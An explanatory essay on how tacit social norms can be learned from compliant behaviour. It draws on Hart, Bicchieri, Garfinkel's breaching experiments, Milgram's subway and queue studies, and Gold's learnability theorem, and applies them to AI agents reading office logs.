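# Tacit norms, breaches and the missing negative examples: what can be learned from people who comply

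## What is a tacit norm, and why does obedience hide it?

Social norms are the informal rules of groups, such as how close to stand, who speaks first and what one may ask a colleague about money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as rules that define what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a group in different situations. They typically appear as regular patterns of behaviour that sanctions and social pressure keep in place. Most are unwritten, and people follow them without reflection and often could not put them into words. Though this rarely troubles people who already share the norms, it makes them hard to learn from conduct alone. AI agents, programs that book, buy, write and file things on a person's behalf, now face this difficulty too.

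Take a café with twelve tables. For months the regulars sit at tables 1 to 8 and never at 9 to 12. A watcher across the street could explain this in three ways. There may be a prohibition, because the four tables belong to a chess club that has met there for years and anyone else who sat down would be rebuked. The tables may be unattractive, because they are next to the toilets and in a draught. Or it may never have occurred to anyone to sit there, because the tables are round a corner and the regulars always turn left when they come in. All three explanations predict that the watcher will see eight tables in use and four empty every day.

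We can tell these explanations apart only when somebody sits down at table 10. If sitting there is prohibited, the person will get a look, a cough or a word from the waiter. If there is only a draught, the person gets cold. If nobody had thought of sitting there, nothing happens, or other regulars follow. More than one explanation can also be true at once. H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, remarks in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that some laws prohibit things which many people "would never think of doing". Similarly, the café may have a rule about tables 9 to 12 that most regulars have never needed.

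Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who analyses norms using game theory, gives the general version of the argument in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Observers usually do not see people do what a norm forbids, and they cannot tell from the absence alone whether a prohibition or something else prevents it. She argues that they have to examine people's beliefs and expectations to find out.

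### The terms

A *norm* is a shared standard that sorts acts into acceptable and unacceptable and that people hold one another to, such as queueing at a bus stop. A *tacit norm* is a norm that people follow and enforce but do not normally state, and often could not state if asked. For example, most adults know how long they may look at a stranger on the pavement, but few could say how many seconds that is. A *breach* is an act that violates a norm, whether by accident, for gain or as an experiment. A man whose phone rings during a funeral commits a breach even if he only forgot to switch it off. A *sanction* is any response that marks an act as a breach, from a glance or a silence to exclusion or punishment. The mourners who turn to look at the man are sanctioning him.

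A *compliant record* is a set of observations of people acting within the norms, with few or no breaches, such as a month of footage from an office lift in which everyone stands facing the door. A *positive example* is an act that the learner knows to be acceptable, such as a dinner guest taking a second helping when the host offers it. A *negative example* is an act that the learner knows to be forbidden, such as a guest eating from a stranger's plate, which makes the table go quiet. The *boundary* is the line between the acts a norm permits and those it forbids. One social circle may allow guests to arrive fifteen minutes late to a dinner party and another may allow an hour, and a guest who has always come on time doesn't know the limit.

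### Habits and rules

We still need to distinguish a norm from something people merely happen to do. Hart's opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, compares two regular patterns in English life. People in a group may all go to the cinema every week, and men take off their hats in church. A tally of behaviour would treat these patterns alike, but only the second is something people would say one *must* do.

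Hart distinguishes habits from rules by how people respond to deviation. For a group to have a habit, its members need only behave alike, and a person who stays at home on cinema night need not face any criticism. Where there is a rule, people regard deviation as a fault and put pressure on anyone who threatens to deviate. They also regard the deviation as a good reason for criticism, and so do the people criticised, apart from a minority of hardened offenders. The man who keeps his hat on in church, for example, accepts that his neighbour's whispered criticism is justified.

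Hart adds that at least some members must regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, which he calls the internal aspect of rules. Chess players move the queen in similar ways, but they also have views about how anybody ought to move it, and voice them when an opponent gets it wrong. Hart distinguishes this attitude from a feeling of compulsion, since a person can accept a rule without feeling compelled. He does not specify how many members must take this attitude, or for how long, and compares that question to asking how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

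The seating in the café is the same whether the regulars are following a rule or a habit. The difference lies in what they would think and do about a stranger at table 10. It is a rule if they would think "he can't sit there" and would expect the stranger to see why once told, and a habit if they would shrug.

*Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a later chapter of Hart's book, describes an observer whose position is close to that of an AI agent. He pays no attention to how a group sees its own rules and records only the regularities of its behaviour, including the hostile reactions, reproofs and punishments that follow deviations. After a time he can correlate deviation with hostility and predict the hostility fairly well, perhaps well enough to live among the group without getting into trouble. Hart thinks he still misses something. He is like a person who has watched a traffic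 signal for a while and concludes only that cars will probably stop when the light turns red, without seeing that the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

Hart meant the example to show how little such an observer understands. But the observer has much more evidence than the watcher at the café, because he has seen deviations and what came after them. Without them he would have nothing to correlate, and would lose even the limited, predictive knowledge that Hart was willing to grant him. People also react to *threatened* deviations, as when a waiter steers a newcomer away from table 10 before he has pulled out the chair. A watcher could learn something from that without any breach taking place, but where everyone already knows the norm such moments will be rare too.

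### What people expect of one another

Bicchieri starts from the reasons people have for conforming. In her definition, R is a rule of behaviour for situations of type S, and S is a "mixed-motive game", a situation in which people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large part of that population meets two conditions:

- They know that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
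- They prefer to conform to R in those situations on condition that they believe enough other people conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people expect them to conform (a normative expectation). Some people will also need to believe that the others may sanction them.

The key words are "on condition that". In the chapter *Diagnosing Norms* of *Norms in the Wild* (2016), Bicchieri sorts shared behaviour by what it depends on. A custom is something people do whatever their neighbours do, such as putting up umbrellas in the rain. A woman who buys very high heels because the fashionable people in her circle wear them is following a descriptive norm. She cares what others do, but nobody will reproach her for wearing flat shoes. Only a social norm also depends on people's belief that others think they ought to follow it. Bicchieri notes that a custom and a descriptive norm may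 look identical to an observer. A social norm that nobody breaks may look the same too. The empty tables could be explained by any of the three, since each regular may dislike the draught, copy the others, or believe that the others would mind.

(Bicchieri's category is narrower than "norm" in the ordinary sense. She counts etiquette and traffic rules as conventions, because people generally want to follow them once others do. The wider sense, a standard that people hold one another to, takes in a good many of those as well.)

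Her treatment of the prisoner's dilemma shows how uniform compliance can conceal people's motives. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A pure altruist, paired with someone who cares only about money, cooperates whatever the partner does. A person following a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. The norm follower therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. After a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation, nobody could tell the altruist from the norm follower. A single round in which each expected the partner to defect would reveal the difference, because only the altruist would still cooperate.

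Bicchieri makes this dependence part of the definition. A person follows a social norm only if she would stop wanting to conform if she came to believe that others did not conform or did not expect her to. This can be true even if she has never thought about it. Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually truthful man whether he would still tell the truth in a world where people systematically lied. He can answer, but he has probably never considered the question, and he may be surprised to find that he would be ready to lie. People become aware of the beliefs behind such automatic conduct only when something challenges those beliefs. This largely explains why norms stay tacit, and why the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students deliberately break everyday expectations.

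Hart and Bicchieri disagree about much else, but both define a norm partly by what would happen if things went differently. Hart looks at how people respond to a deviation and whether they think the response is justified. Bicchieri looks at what a person would prefer if others stopped conforming or stopped expecting her to conform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports another account, by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, in which the mark of a norm is accountability, meaning that it puts people in a position to praise and blame one another. Blame also requires a deviation. Praise could in principle appear in a record of compliance, but people seldom praise each other for simply following a norm.

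### A record without breaches

An AI agent that learns how an office works from its calendars and booking logs is in much the same position as the watcher. Suppose nobody has booked the fourth-floor meeting room on a Friday afternoon in two years. There may be an unwritten understanding that some of the staff use it for prayer then. Or the heating may be poor, or people may not want meetings at that hour. If somebody asks the agent to find a room for Friday at two, the log will list the fourth floor as free whichever explanation is true.

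The more reliably people follow a norm, the fewer breaches there are to learn from. A log of ten thousand occasions will hold about a hundred breaches if staff break the norm one time in a hundred, but most likely none if they break it one time in a hundred thousand. Bicchieri expects some opportunistic transgression wherever a norm conflicts with self-interest, so the number of breaches does not reflect how important a norm is. An office will produce plenty of evidence about the norm against taking other people's milk, and perhaps none about a far more serious norm that nobody is tempted to break. She also points out that people sometimes endorse a norm in public and deviate in private, so a record may show compliance only because it was made in public.

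Even acts of compliance can be missing. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 report on the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no one could offer help and create a debt, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share the catch. On Bicchieri's reading, the Ik had a norm of reciprocity but avoided every situation in which it applied, so an observer who counted gifts would have concluded that they had no such norm.

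The possibility that nobody has thought of an act matters more for a program than for a new colleague. A program can reserve every room in the building for a year in seconds. No employee has ever done that, probably because it would be tedious and pointless, so nobody has had to object. The absence of such bookings from the log is therefore very poor evidence about whether people would accept them.

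### Two errors

A learner can misplace the boundary by treating a forbidden act as permitted or a permitted act as forbidden. The agent makes the first mistake if it books a sales meeting into the prayer room. It makes the second if it reports that no room is available when the fourth floor is empty because of a bad radiator.

Further compliant data can correct the over-cautious error. A newcomer to the café who has seen people only at tables 1 to 6 might conclude that the rest are off limits. If a regular then sits at table 7 and nobody reacts, that one positive example refutes his belief. But if a newcomer believes that all twelve tables are open to everyone, no compliant act will ever contradict him, even if he watches regulars sit at tables 1 to 8 for ten years. Their absence from the other four may make a prohibition more probable, given some assumption about how people would spread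 out if they were free to.

Correcting over-caution also has limits. Someone has to perform the permitted act, and nobody will if nobody has thought of it. The example also has to be a true positive. A booking log doesn't record disapproval, so a breach that met with a disapproving silence can look the same in the log as an act that everyone accepted. And an act may be acceptable only for some people or on some occasions. Bicchieri mentions norms of revenge, which usually apply to members of a kinship group and lapse if the death was a proven accident. In the café, seeing the owner's sister at table 9 is little evidence that anyone else may sit there.

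If a learner revises its view only when an observation contradicts it, more data of the same kind can therefore only widen what it counts as permitted. An agent that starts out too cautious will permit more as the record grows, which is right as long as the record contains no breaches, but one that starts out too permissive will stay that way until it sees a negative example or somebody tells it the rule.

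## What did the breaching experiments do, and what can a breach show?

An observer who lacks negative examples can produce some by breaking a norm and watching how people respond. Harold Garfinkel, who founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods ordinary people use to make sense of one another's conduct, turned this into a research method. Sociologists usually explained a stable social arrangement by looking for what kept it stable. In a 1963 paper on trust, published in Russian as *Концепция и экспериментальные исследования «доверия» как условия стабильных согласованных действий* (2009), Garfinkel proposed starting with the stable arrangement and asking what one would have to do to disrupt it.

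### Background expectancies

"Background expectancies" is Garfinkel's term for what people take for granted when they interpret what others are doing. People rely on these expectations constantly but cannot list them. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, Garfinkel (1967) calls the features of everyday talk that depend on them "seen but unnoticed". One example in the trust paper is a picture on the wall behind the listener. The speaker assumes that the listener would see it too if he turned his head, but probably never thinks about this and might be unable to put it into words.

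Garfinkel first worked out the idea using games, where the rules are easier to find. In noughts and crosses, the players take turns. A player expects this whether or not it suits her, expects it to bind her opponent as well, and expects him to expect the same of her. Garfinkel calls a rule that players treat this way a basic rule. In his sense, people "trust" one another when these three expectations govern how they deal with each other, which has little to do with believing that someone is honest. The basic rules leave a player free to open in the corner or the centre. A bad opening may lose her the game, but taking two turns in a row leaves her opponent unsure what game they are playing.

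Garfinkel borrowed the philosopher Alfred Schutz's list of assumptions that people make in everyday life. One is that two people would see much the same things if they changed places. Another is that the differences in their personal histories don't matter for what they are doing. Garfinkel then gave students assignments that required them to act as if one of these assumptions were false.

### Noughts and crosses

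In the altered game, 67 students played noughts and crosses with 253 people, from children of five to adults in their sixties. The student asked the other person to go first. After the person marked a square, the student erased the mark, redrew it in a different square and then took a turn, trying to give no sign that anything was odd.

The students reported a reaction from 240 of the 253 players. About half (131) asked for or demanded an explanation, and another 66 accused the student, criticised the move or claimed to see through it. When asked, in effect, whose fault the strange game was, 184 blamed the student, 20 thought they themselves must be playing wrongly, and the other 49 thought both could play properly but were spoiling the game.

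Garfinkel then compared how upset people were with how they had made sense of the move. Thirty players decided that the student was playing some new game, and only one of them was strongly disturbed. Of the 103 who went on treating it as noughts and crosses, and so saw the student as a cheat, 51 were strongly disturbed. Among players who gave up on noughts and crosses but had no other game in mind, the figure was 29 per cent. Garfinkel concluded that a breach is most bewildering to people who try to fit it into the existing rules, and much less so to those who suppose that the rules have changed.

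Garfinkel also concluded that the disturbance did not depend on the players' age, their sex or how well they knew the student. His figures support this better for sex and acquaintance than for age. Twenty-seven of 55 children under twelve were strongly disturbed, against 40 of 145 people aged 18 to 35, though the overall differences between age groups fell just short of statistical significance. Garfinkel remarks that the trick worked more reliably on young children. Many adults stopped playing without harming their relations with the student, which was one reason he turned to situations that were harder to leave.

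### Asking people what they mean

Next he told students to start an ordinary conversation with a friend or acquaintance and to insist that the other person clarify commonplace remarks. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five such conversations. When a woman told a student in her car pool that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She was stunned for a moment, then replied with some hostility, "A flat tire is a flat tire." Another student answered a friend's cheerful "How are you?" by asking whether the question concerned his health, his finances, his school work or his peace of mind. The friend went red and said he had only been trying to be polite and did not care how the student was.

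Garfinkel took these responses as evidence that people are entitled to leave a great deal unsaid and require others to fill in the rest. He had also asked students to write out what people in a conversation said and, beside it, what they had understood. One husband told his wife that their son Dana had put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted up. She asked whether he had taken Dana to the record shop. The student needed several times as many words to explain why her question followed, covering the boy's height, the drive home from nursery school and the errands the husband might have run on the way. Someone who asks for all of this during the conversation is refusing to fill in what the speaker left unsaid.

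Some people found a way to treat the breach as normal instead of losing their temper. The thirty players who thought they had met a new game did this, and so did a husband in the 1963 paper. He asked his wife whether she had taken his shirts to be cleaned, and she asked which shirts he meant, and what he meant by taking them. He was puzzled and then annoyed, but finally treated it as a joke and asked again in small steps, each needing only a yes or a no. She reported that this had ruined the experiment.

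### Lodgers in the family home

For another assignment, students spent between fifteen minutes and an hour at home behaving as if they were lodgers. They were to be polite and reserved, address their families formally and speak only when spoken to. In five of the 49 cases Garfinkel counted, the student refused to try, four because they were afraid and one because her mother had a heart condition. In another four, the attempt failed. Two families treated it as a joke throughout, a third suspected a hidden reason but did not care what it was, and in the fourth the parents decided that their daughter was being so agreeable because she wanted something.

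In the remaining four-fifths of cases the families were shocked, bewildered, embarrassed or angry. They asked whether the student was ill, had been fired or had gone mad. When one student asked his mother in front of her friends whether he might have a snack from the refrigerator, she told him he had been helping himself for years without asking. Relatives suggested causes such as overwork or a quarrel with a girlfriend, and when these explanations failed, some of them withdrew or retaliated. A father told his son to leave the house if he could not treat his mother decently. The students' explanations afterwards always repaired the situation, but few of the families were amused, and one sister, speaking for all four relatives, asked for no more experiments.

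In Garfinkel's interpretation, the students had broken the expectation that everyone in a household uses the same knowledge of how its members are related to make sense of what anyone does. A son who behaves like a lodger is polite by the standards for lodgers, but the family judged him by the standards for a son.

### Bargaining over fixed prices

Garfinkel also sent students into shops to haggle over goods with a standard price. The trouble they expected often did not occur. They were anxious while waiting to do the assignment and when approaching the sales assistant, but their anxiety eased once the conversation began, and they were surprised to find that they had some chance of getting a lower price.

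Before the assignment, a record of the students' shopping would have shown them always paying the price on the label. They would have said they were following a rule, and cited the embarrassment they expected if they broke it. Yet when they haggled, many shops did not enforce the rule. Perhaps it did not exist there, and customers were obeying a prohibition that the staff did not share. Or the assistants may have disapproved but had reason to stay polite to a customer. The haggling alone does not show which explanation is right, but it does show how fear of a sanction can keep people from finding out that the sanction is unlikely. The newcomer who believes that most of a café's tables are off limits makes the same over-cautious error.

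### Demonstrations, and an actual experiment

Garfinkel asked readers to regard these everyday procedures as demonstrations, not experiments, and to be cautious in judging the results. The students received only spoken instructions and did the assignments unsupervised, as homework. They wrote informal accounts of what people had said and done, with no restriction except to leave out interpretation. There was also no comparison group, and usually only the person who committed the breach recorded the response. The demonstrations establish that such reactions occur and what they can be like, but they are weak evidence of how often the reactions occur.

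Stanley Milgram, a social psychologist, and his colleague John Sabini took a more quantitative approach in *On Maintaining Social Norms* (1978). On the New York subway, the first person to reach a seat keeps it, and strangers do not normally talk to one another. Milgram called these "residual rules", meaning rules that people substantially agree on but do not notice until somebody breaks them. His experimenters, who were visibly able to stand, asked seated passengers to give up their seats.

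In the basic version, the experimenters asked for a passenger's seat and gave no reason. In another, they added that they could not read their book standing up. In a third, two experimenters who had entered by different doors talked briefly before the request, where the passenger could hear them. One asked whether it would be all right to ask someone for a seat, and the other replied, "I don't know."

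| What the passenger heard | Gave up the seat | Slid over to make room | Kept the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request with no reason | 56.0% | 12.3% | 31.7% |
| A request with a trivial reason | 37.2% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| A conversation about asking, then the request | 26.8% | 9.8% | 63.4% |

More than two-thirds of the passengers who were given no reason made room in some way. Milgram and Sabini suggested that these people had supplied a reason themselves, for instance that the experimenter was ill, and so did not see a breach. The remark about the book ruled out such reasons, and fewer people moved. The overheard conversation was meant to give passengers time to prepare a refusal, but it may also have hinted that the request was not all right, since they heard a stranger doubt whether it was.

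The strongest reactions came from the experimenters. Many were tense and embarrassed, could not look at the passenger, or could not say the words and withdrew. Those who did get a seat felt pressure to justify the request and sometimes acted as if they were unwell. The passengers' behaviour alone would suggest that asking for a seat is a fairly successful way of getting one. The evidence for the norm was mainly the distress of the people breaking it, and a program making the same request would have no such distress to report.

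### What does a reaction mean?

People react to things that merely surprise them as well as to things that are forbidden, so a reaction in these studies doesn't by itself show that the act was forbidden. If a man carried a live goose into the café, for example, everyone would look up, but they might not object.

To count as strongly disturbed in Garfinkel's scoring of the altered game, a player had to show surprise, bewilderment, a smile or laugh, and suspicion or a demand for an explanation. The students also recorded irritation and anger, but Garfinkel did not include these in the scale. The scale therefore measures how much trouble people had understanding the move, and a player could reach the top of it without expressing any disapproval. The better evidence of a norm is that 184 people held the student responsible for playing wrongly. They treated the deviation as a fault, which Hart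 thought distinguished a rule from a habit.

Even when people obviously disapprove of a breach, it may be unclear what they disapprove of. Earl Babbie, who teaches social research methods, had students pick up litter and mend street signs that were not their responsibility, and people reacted with hostility. Babbie concluded that people are not supposed to take charge of public things. But bystanders who saw a student collecting litter often assumed that the student had dropped it, and many joined in when they heard the truth. At least part of their disapproval was directed at littering, which the student had not done.

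What the families of the supposed lodgers said is just as misleading if taken literally. They called the students rude and inconsiderate, so a learner who believed them would advise being even more polite next time. The mother with the refrigerator was more helpful, because her complaint included the norm that her son could take food without asking. Likewise, when a student put a nought where it did not belong, some opponents told him to put it in a square, while others only asked what he was playing. A learner can infer from an angry "What's the matter with you?" that something has gone wrong, but needs a correction to find out what.

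### How much of the boundary does one breach show?

Even a clear rebuke provides only one negative example. Suppose a woman objects when a stranger stands 20 centimetres away from her, but not when he stands 100 centimetres away. Her limit could be anywhere in the 80 centimetres between. The stranger could narrow that range to 2.5 centimetres in five more attempts by trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time, if she stayed and reacted consistently.

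In that calculation, the norm depends only on distance. But the acceptable distance varies with whether the carriage is crowded, whether the two people know each other, whether one of them is a doctor, and other features. Ten such features, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and in principle the limit could differ in every one. Experimenters already know a good deal about how people behave, so they assume that most features make no difference and don't test every combination.

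Experimenters also draw on this prior knowledge when they think of breaches to try. Garfinkel had Schutz's list, and his students had grown up in the society whose expectations they were disrupting. Milgram knew that people are not supposed to ask strangers for their seats. An outsider without this knowledge would have to choose among countless possible acts, and most of them would teach him nothing because nobody would mind them, such as wearing a green tie or boarding the train at the rear door.

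The point has some limits, because breaches do sometimes reveal expectations that nobody had thought about. Garfinkel reports that when he moved from games to real life, he was taken aback by the apparently endless variety of events that produced unpleasant surprises. Standing almost against someone while talking to them caused anxiety and indignation, as he might have predicted, but so did saying "hello" at the *end* of a conversation. From this he concluded that people become upset because their sense of what is going on is under threat, not because the particular rule is sacred to them. If he is right, the strength of a reaction is a poor guide to the norm's importance, since a misplaced greeting may cause as much consternation as a serious wrong.

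### Breaches that nobody remarks on

Joan Emerson's *Nothing Unusual is Happening* gives a learner reasons not to treat silence as permission. Emerson, a sociologist, argues that social encounters are biased towards pretending that all is normal. Carrying on as before is much easier than calling an act a violation. The accuser must first get the others to accept that something unusual is happening, then establish what the act was and that a rule prohibits it, and the person accused can dispute each step.

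She describes hospital staff who responded blandly when a patient in traction claimed to have been walking round the ward, and later gossiped about such patients' "weird" behaviour. In one of her less benign cases, a man who deliberately touches a woman in a crowd can rely on the woman's embarrassment, since she may prefer to treat the contact as an accident rather than draw attention to it. In both cases people noticed the oddity or the offence, but a record of the encounter would show no objection.

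Emerson thinks that three conditions favour silence. Events are often ambiguous, and somebody who isn't sure what has happened can always just go on with what he was doing. Most people also want to avoid a fuss. And whoever complains takes a risk, because others may disbelieve him or decide that he is the one with the problem. She also lists eight circumstances in which people are more likely to object:

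- they are too emotional to keep up a casual manner;
- going along with the act would demand a complicated performance from them;
- they are certain that something unusual is happening;
- they are committed to the rule;
- they have experience of objecting in similar situations;
- they dislike the person who is acting as if all were normal;
- they have higher status than that person, or little respect for his judgement;
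- objecting would not require anything drastic.

Only the third and fourth items have much to do with whether the act was a breach. The rest concern the people present and what they would risk by objecting. Status also matters in Garfinkel's account. Turowetz and Rawls (2021), in *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967*, read him as saying that people need a minimum of equality and reciprocity to make sense of one another. So a junior employee's silence in front of a director is especially poor evidence that the director has done nothing wrong.

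One of the students' reports in the trust paper shows how complete the concealment can be. A graduate student approached a distinguished physicist who was waiting outside a university dining room, pretended to take him for the head waiter and demanded a table. He protested, but she would not listen. Eventually he led her to a table, drew out a chair and bowed, and an onlooker would have seen a waiter seating a guest. He later told her he had wondered whether she was mad, and had hoped she would leave him alone if he did as she asked.

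Emerson argues for a general bias on limited evidence. She relies on observation and two detailed cases, and doesn't count how often people let a breach pass. One case is a gynaecological examination in which the patient, unusually, refused to go along with the staff's insistence that everything was routine. The other is a newspaper story about two masked men who tried to rob a party of 36 women in Stockton, California. The guests had been playing pranks all evening and took the robbery for another one. They laughed, one of them grabbed the gun to see what it was made of, and the men left with nothing. The story does at least show that people can fail to recognise a breach of a rule that nobody doubts.

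Milgram and three colleagues published better numbers in 1986, from a study of queues. Experimenters pushed into 129 queues in New York, usually between the third and fourth person, with a neutral "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here." Somebody objected in 54 per cent of cases when one person pushed in, and in 91.3 per cent when two did so together. But the figure was 5 per cent when one person pushed in and two of the researchers' confederates were already standing passively in the queue. People further back may have thought that objecting was up to whoever stood directly behind the intruder.

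The breach was pushing in each time, but the chance of an objection ranged from one in twenty to nine in ten. We can work out how much a newcomer learns when nobody objects. Suppose he starts by thinking it equally likely that pushing in is prohibited in a queue and that it is allowed, and assume that people never object where it is allowed. If people object 54 per cent of the time where it is prohibited, one silent response should reduce his estimate of the probability of a prohibition from 50 per cent to about 32. If they object 5 per cent of the time, his estimate should fall only to about 49 per cent, so he learns almost nothing from the silence.

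### The "et cetera" objection

Better experiments might reduce the practical difficulties described so far, but Garfinkel's work also contains a deeper objection, about what there is to learn. The clearest example comes from his chess games. Before making a move, he would swap matching pieces on the board, which left the position unchanged. His opponents tried to stop him. They said that it was illegal, though they were not sure, and that he was spoiling the game, and they made him promise not to do it in the next one. When he asked which rule he had broken and pointed out that his chances of winning had not changed, they could not say what was wrong, even to their own satisfaction.

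Garfinkel writes that he could not find a game whose stated rules covered every problem that might arise, or that an ingenious player might create. Anyone who agrees to a list of rules also agrees to an unwritten "et cetera" at the end, which he compares to the unstated terms of a contract. If this holds for chess, it will hold even more for the norms of a family or an office.

Ethnomethodologists conclude that people use norms as resources for working out what somebody is doing, and settle what the norms require on each occasion, so there is no hidden rulebook for an observer to copy out. Garfinkel contrasts this with looking up a meaning in a computer's memory, where the alternatives and the conditions for choosing among them have been fixed in advance. Dana's mother understood "penny in a parking meter" from what she knew about the boy, the car and her husband's errands, not from such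 a list, and she was ready to wait for her husband's next remark to make sense of the last.

Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, makes the same argument about habits and routines. A worker cannot learn from a routine when to use it, so she must already be able to recognise what kind of situation she is in. Rawls cites research by Christian Heath and Paul Luff on British doctors who refused to use an expensive computer system for patient records. Their handwritten entries gave the complaint, diagnosis and treatment in two or three lines. A doctor who put the complaint in quotation marks was telling colleagues not to take it too seriously. An entry with a trivial treatment, no diagnosis and a referral to a social worker suggested that the patient was mentally unstable. The computer records were more complete, but doctors could no longer read these judgements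 from them.

The objection is strong against anyone who hopes to extract a finite list of rules from observations, however many breaches they include. But much of the learning problem remains. The chess players agreed that Garfinkel should stop, although they had no rule to cite. In the altered game of noughts and crosses, nineteen out of twenty people reacted to a move that few of them can have considered before. People evidently can judge whether acts are acceptable without a list of rules, and a newcomer who wants to live among them has to predict how they will judge the next act.

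The objection does undermine the idea that an example keeps its label in a new setting. "How are you in regard to what?" is an offensive reply to a friend's greeting, but a reasonable one to a doctor who has several of the patient's conditions to discuss. A negative example is of little use without the relationship between the people, their purposes and what had just happened, which logs tend to leave out.

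Some acts may not have a label yet. Garfinkel's opponents had probably never formed a view about swapping matching chess pieces until he did it. Likewise, if a customer at the café carries table 10 out to the pavement on the first hot day of the year, the regulars will decide then whether they mind. The earlier record would not contain their answer, though someone who knew them well might have guessed it.

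## What can be learned from compliant behaviour alone, in principle?

Suppose that a norm sorts every possible act into permitted or forbidden, once and for all. Garfinkel would object to this assumption, but it makes the problem precise. A norm is then the set of acts it permits, and a compliant record is a list of acts from that set. The learner has to identify the set from the list. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s, usually with sentences in place of acts and grammars in place of norms.

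### Gold's theorem

*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) traces the field to E. Mark Gold, who wanted a precise model of what it means to be able to speak a language. Gold observed in 1967 that people cannot fully describe a language they speak as rules, so a learner has to rely on examples. People cannot fully describe their tacit norms as rules either, so someone learning those norms also has to rely on examples.

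In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings. The learner knows a family of candidate languages and receives one sentence after another from the true one. The sentences may come in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if at some point it names the right one and never changes its answer afterwards, which Gold called *identification in the limit*. It need not know that it has succeeded. A family is identifiable if a single learner succeeds for every language in it, whatever the order of the sentences.

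A learner might try to work out how late guests may arrive at a dinner party by hearing only about acceptable arrivals. The candidate rules are "up to 1 minute late", "up to 2 minutes late" and so on for every whole number, while arrival times can include fractions of a minute. The learner can find the limit by guessing the smallest whole number of minutes that covers every arrival so far. If the limit is 30 minutes, somebody will sooner or later arrive more than 29 minutes late, and from then on the guess is right.

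Adding one more candidate, "as late as they like", produces a family for which no method works. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a non-technical proof. In it, an opponent chooses the arrivals to defeat a particular learner. The opponent presents arrivals within one minute until the learner settles on "up to 1 minute", then arrivals within two minutes until the learner settles on "up to 2 minutes", and so on.

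If the learner fails to settle on the right limit at some number, perhaps because it has already jumped to "as late as they like", the opponent stays at that number for ever and the learner has failed on an ordinary rule. Otherwise the learner keeps moving up without end, so the arrivals make up a complete record of a party where guests come as late as they like, and the learner has changed its mind infinitely often.

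The same trap works for any family that contains an endless chain of ever larger sets and a set that combines them all. Nothing else about the sets matters. Johnson complains that several well-known authors missed this and blamed the complexity of grammar, or described a single language as unlearnable. A single language is easy to learn, since a learner that always names it will be right. The limits on lateness are about as simple as norms can be, and the difficulty comes entirely from how the candidates nest.

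Gold's theorem does not apply directly to the café, because twelve tables allow only 4,096 possible sets of permitted tables. The guess "exactly the tables that people have used so far" will end up right, provided that somebody eventually uses every permitted table. Gold's model guarantees this, but a real record does not. If tables 9 to 12 are draughty, they may stay empty for good even if they are permitted, and the record will fit both "tables 1 to 8" and "all twelve tables". This obstacle is more basic than Gold's because it arises with only two candidate rules.

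### Tell-tales

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families a learner can identify from positive examples. Every set L in the family must have a *tell-tale*, a finite collection T of its members such that no set in the family contains all of T while being strictly smaller than L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without any danger of having guessed too wide, because no narrower candidate fits what it has seen. (If the learner has to be a computer program, Angluin also requires a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale.)

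The rule "up to 30 minutes" has a tell-tale with one member, an arrival exactly 30 minutes late, because every candidate rule that permits it also permits all earlier arrivals. The rule "as late as they like" has no tell-tale, because a narrower rule fits any finite collection of arrivals. If the latest arrival was four hours late, for example, "up to 240 minutes" fits them all.

Some fairly rich families pass the test. Angluin showed this for pattern languages, each of which consists of all the ways to fill the blanks in a template such as "Dear *x*, thank you for *y*". If every blank must contain something, a template can't be longer than any letter written from it, so seeing one such letter leaves only finitely many possible templates. This reasoning fails if writers may leave blanks empty. Lange and colleagues report that for many years nobody knew whether the family that allows empty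 blanks was learnable, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it was not for alphabets of several sizes.

Tell-tales are necessary because, as with the newcomers to the café, a permitted act can refute a guess that is too narrow, but only a breach can refute one that is too wide. Identification by enumeration, a method that Gold used, shows the consequences. The learner numbers the candidates and always guesses the first one that fits every example so far. If it receives labelled negative examples as well as positive ones, it can rule out every wrong candidate listed before the true one. Each of these disagrees with the true candidate about some act, and the label for that act eventually arrives. Since only finitely many candidates come before the true one, the learner eventually settles on it.

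A learner with only positive examples gets stuck if a candidate ahead of the true norm on its list permits everything the true norm permits and more. Putting narrower candidates first solves this for many families of norms. But in the dinner party example, "as late as they like" would have to come after infinitely many other candidates, so it can't have a position on the list.

### Brandom's objection

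Gold's learner starts with a family of candidates, but the philosopher Robert Brandom raises a difficulty about where they come from. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he criticises the view that a norm is just a regularity in what people do. Any finite series of acts fits countless regularities. Brandom calls this the problem of gerrymandering and develops it from Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

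The café's regulars have always sat at tables 1 to 8. Their seating also fits the patterns "tables 1 to 8 until the end of 2030, and any table afterwards" and "tables 1 to 8, or table 10 if wearing a hat". A man in a hat who sits at table 10 breaks the first pattern but fits the third. Nothing in the earlier seating makes the first pattern, rather than the third, the norm.

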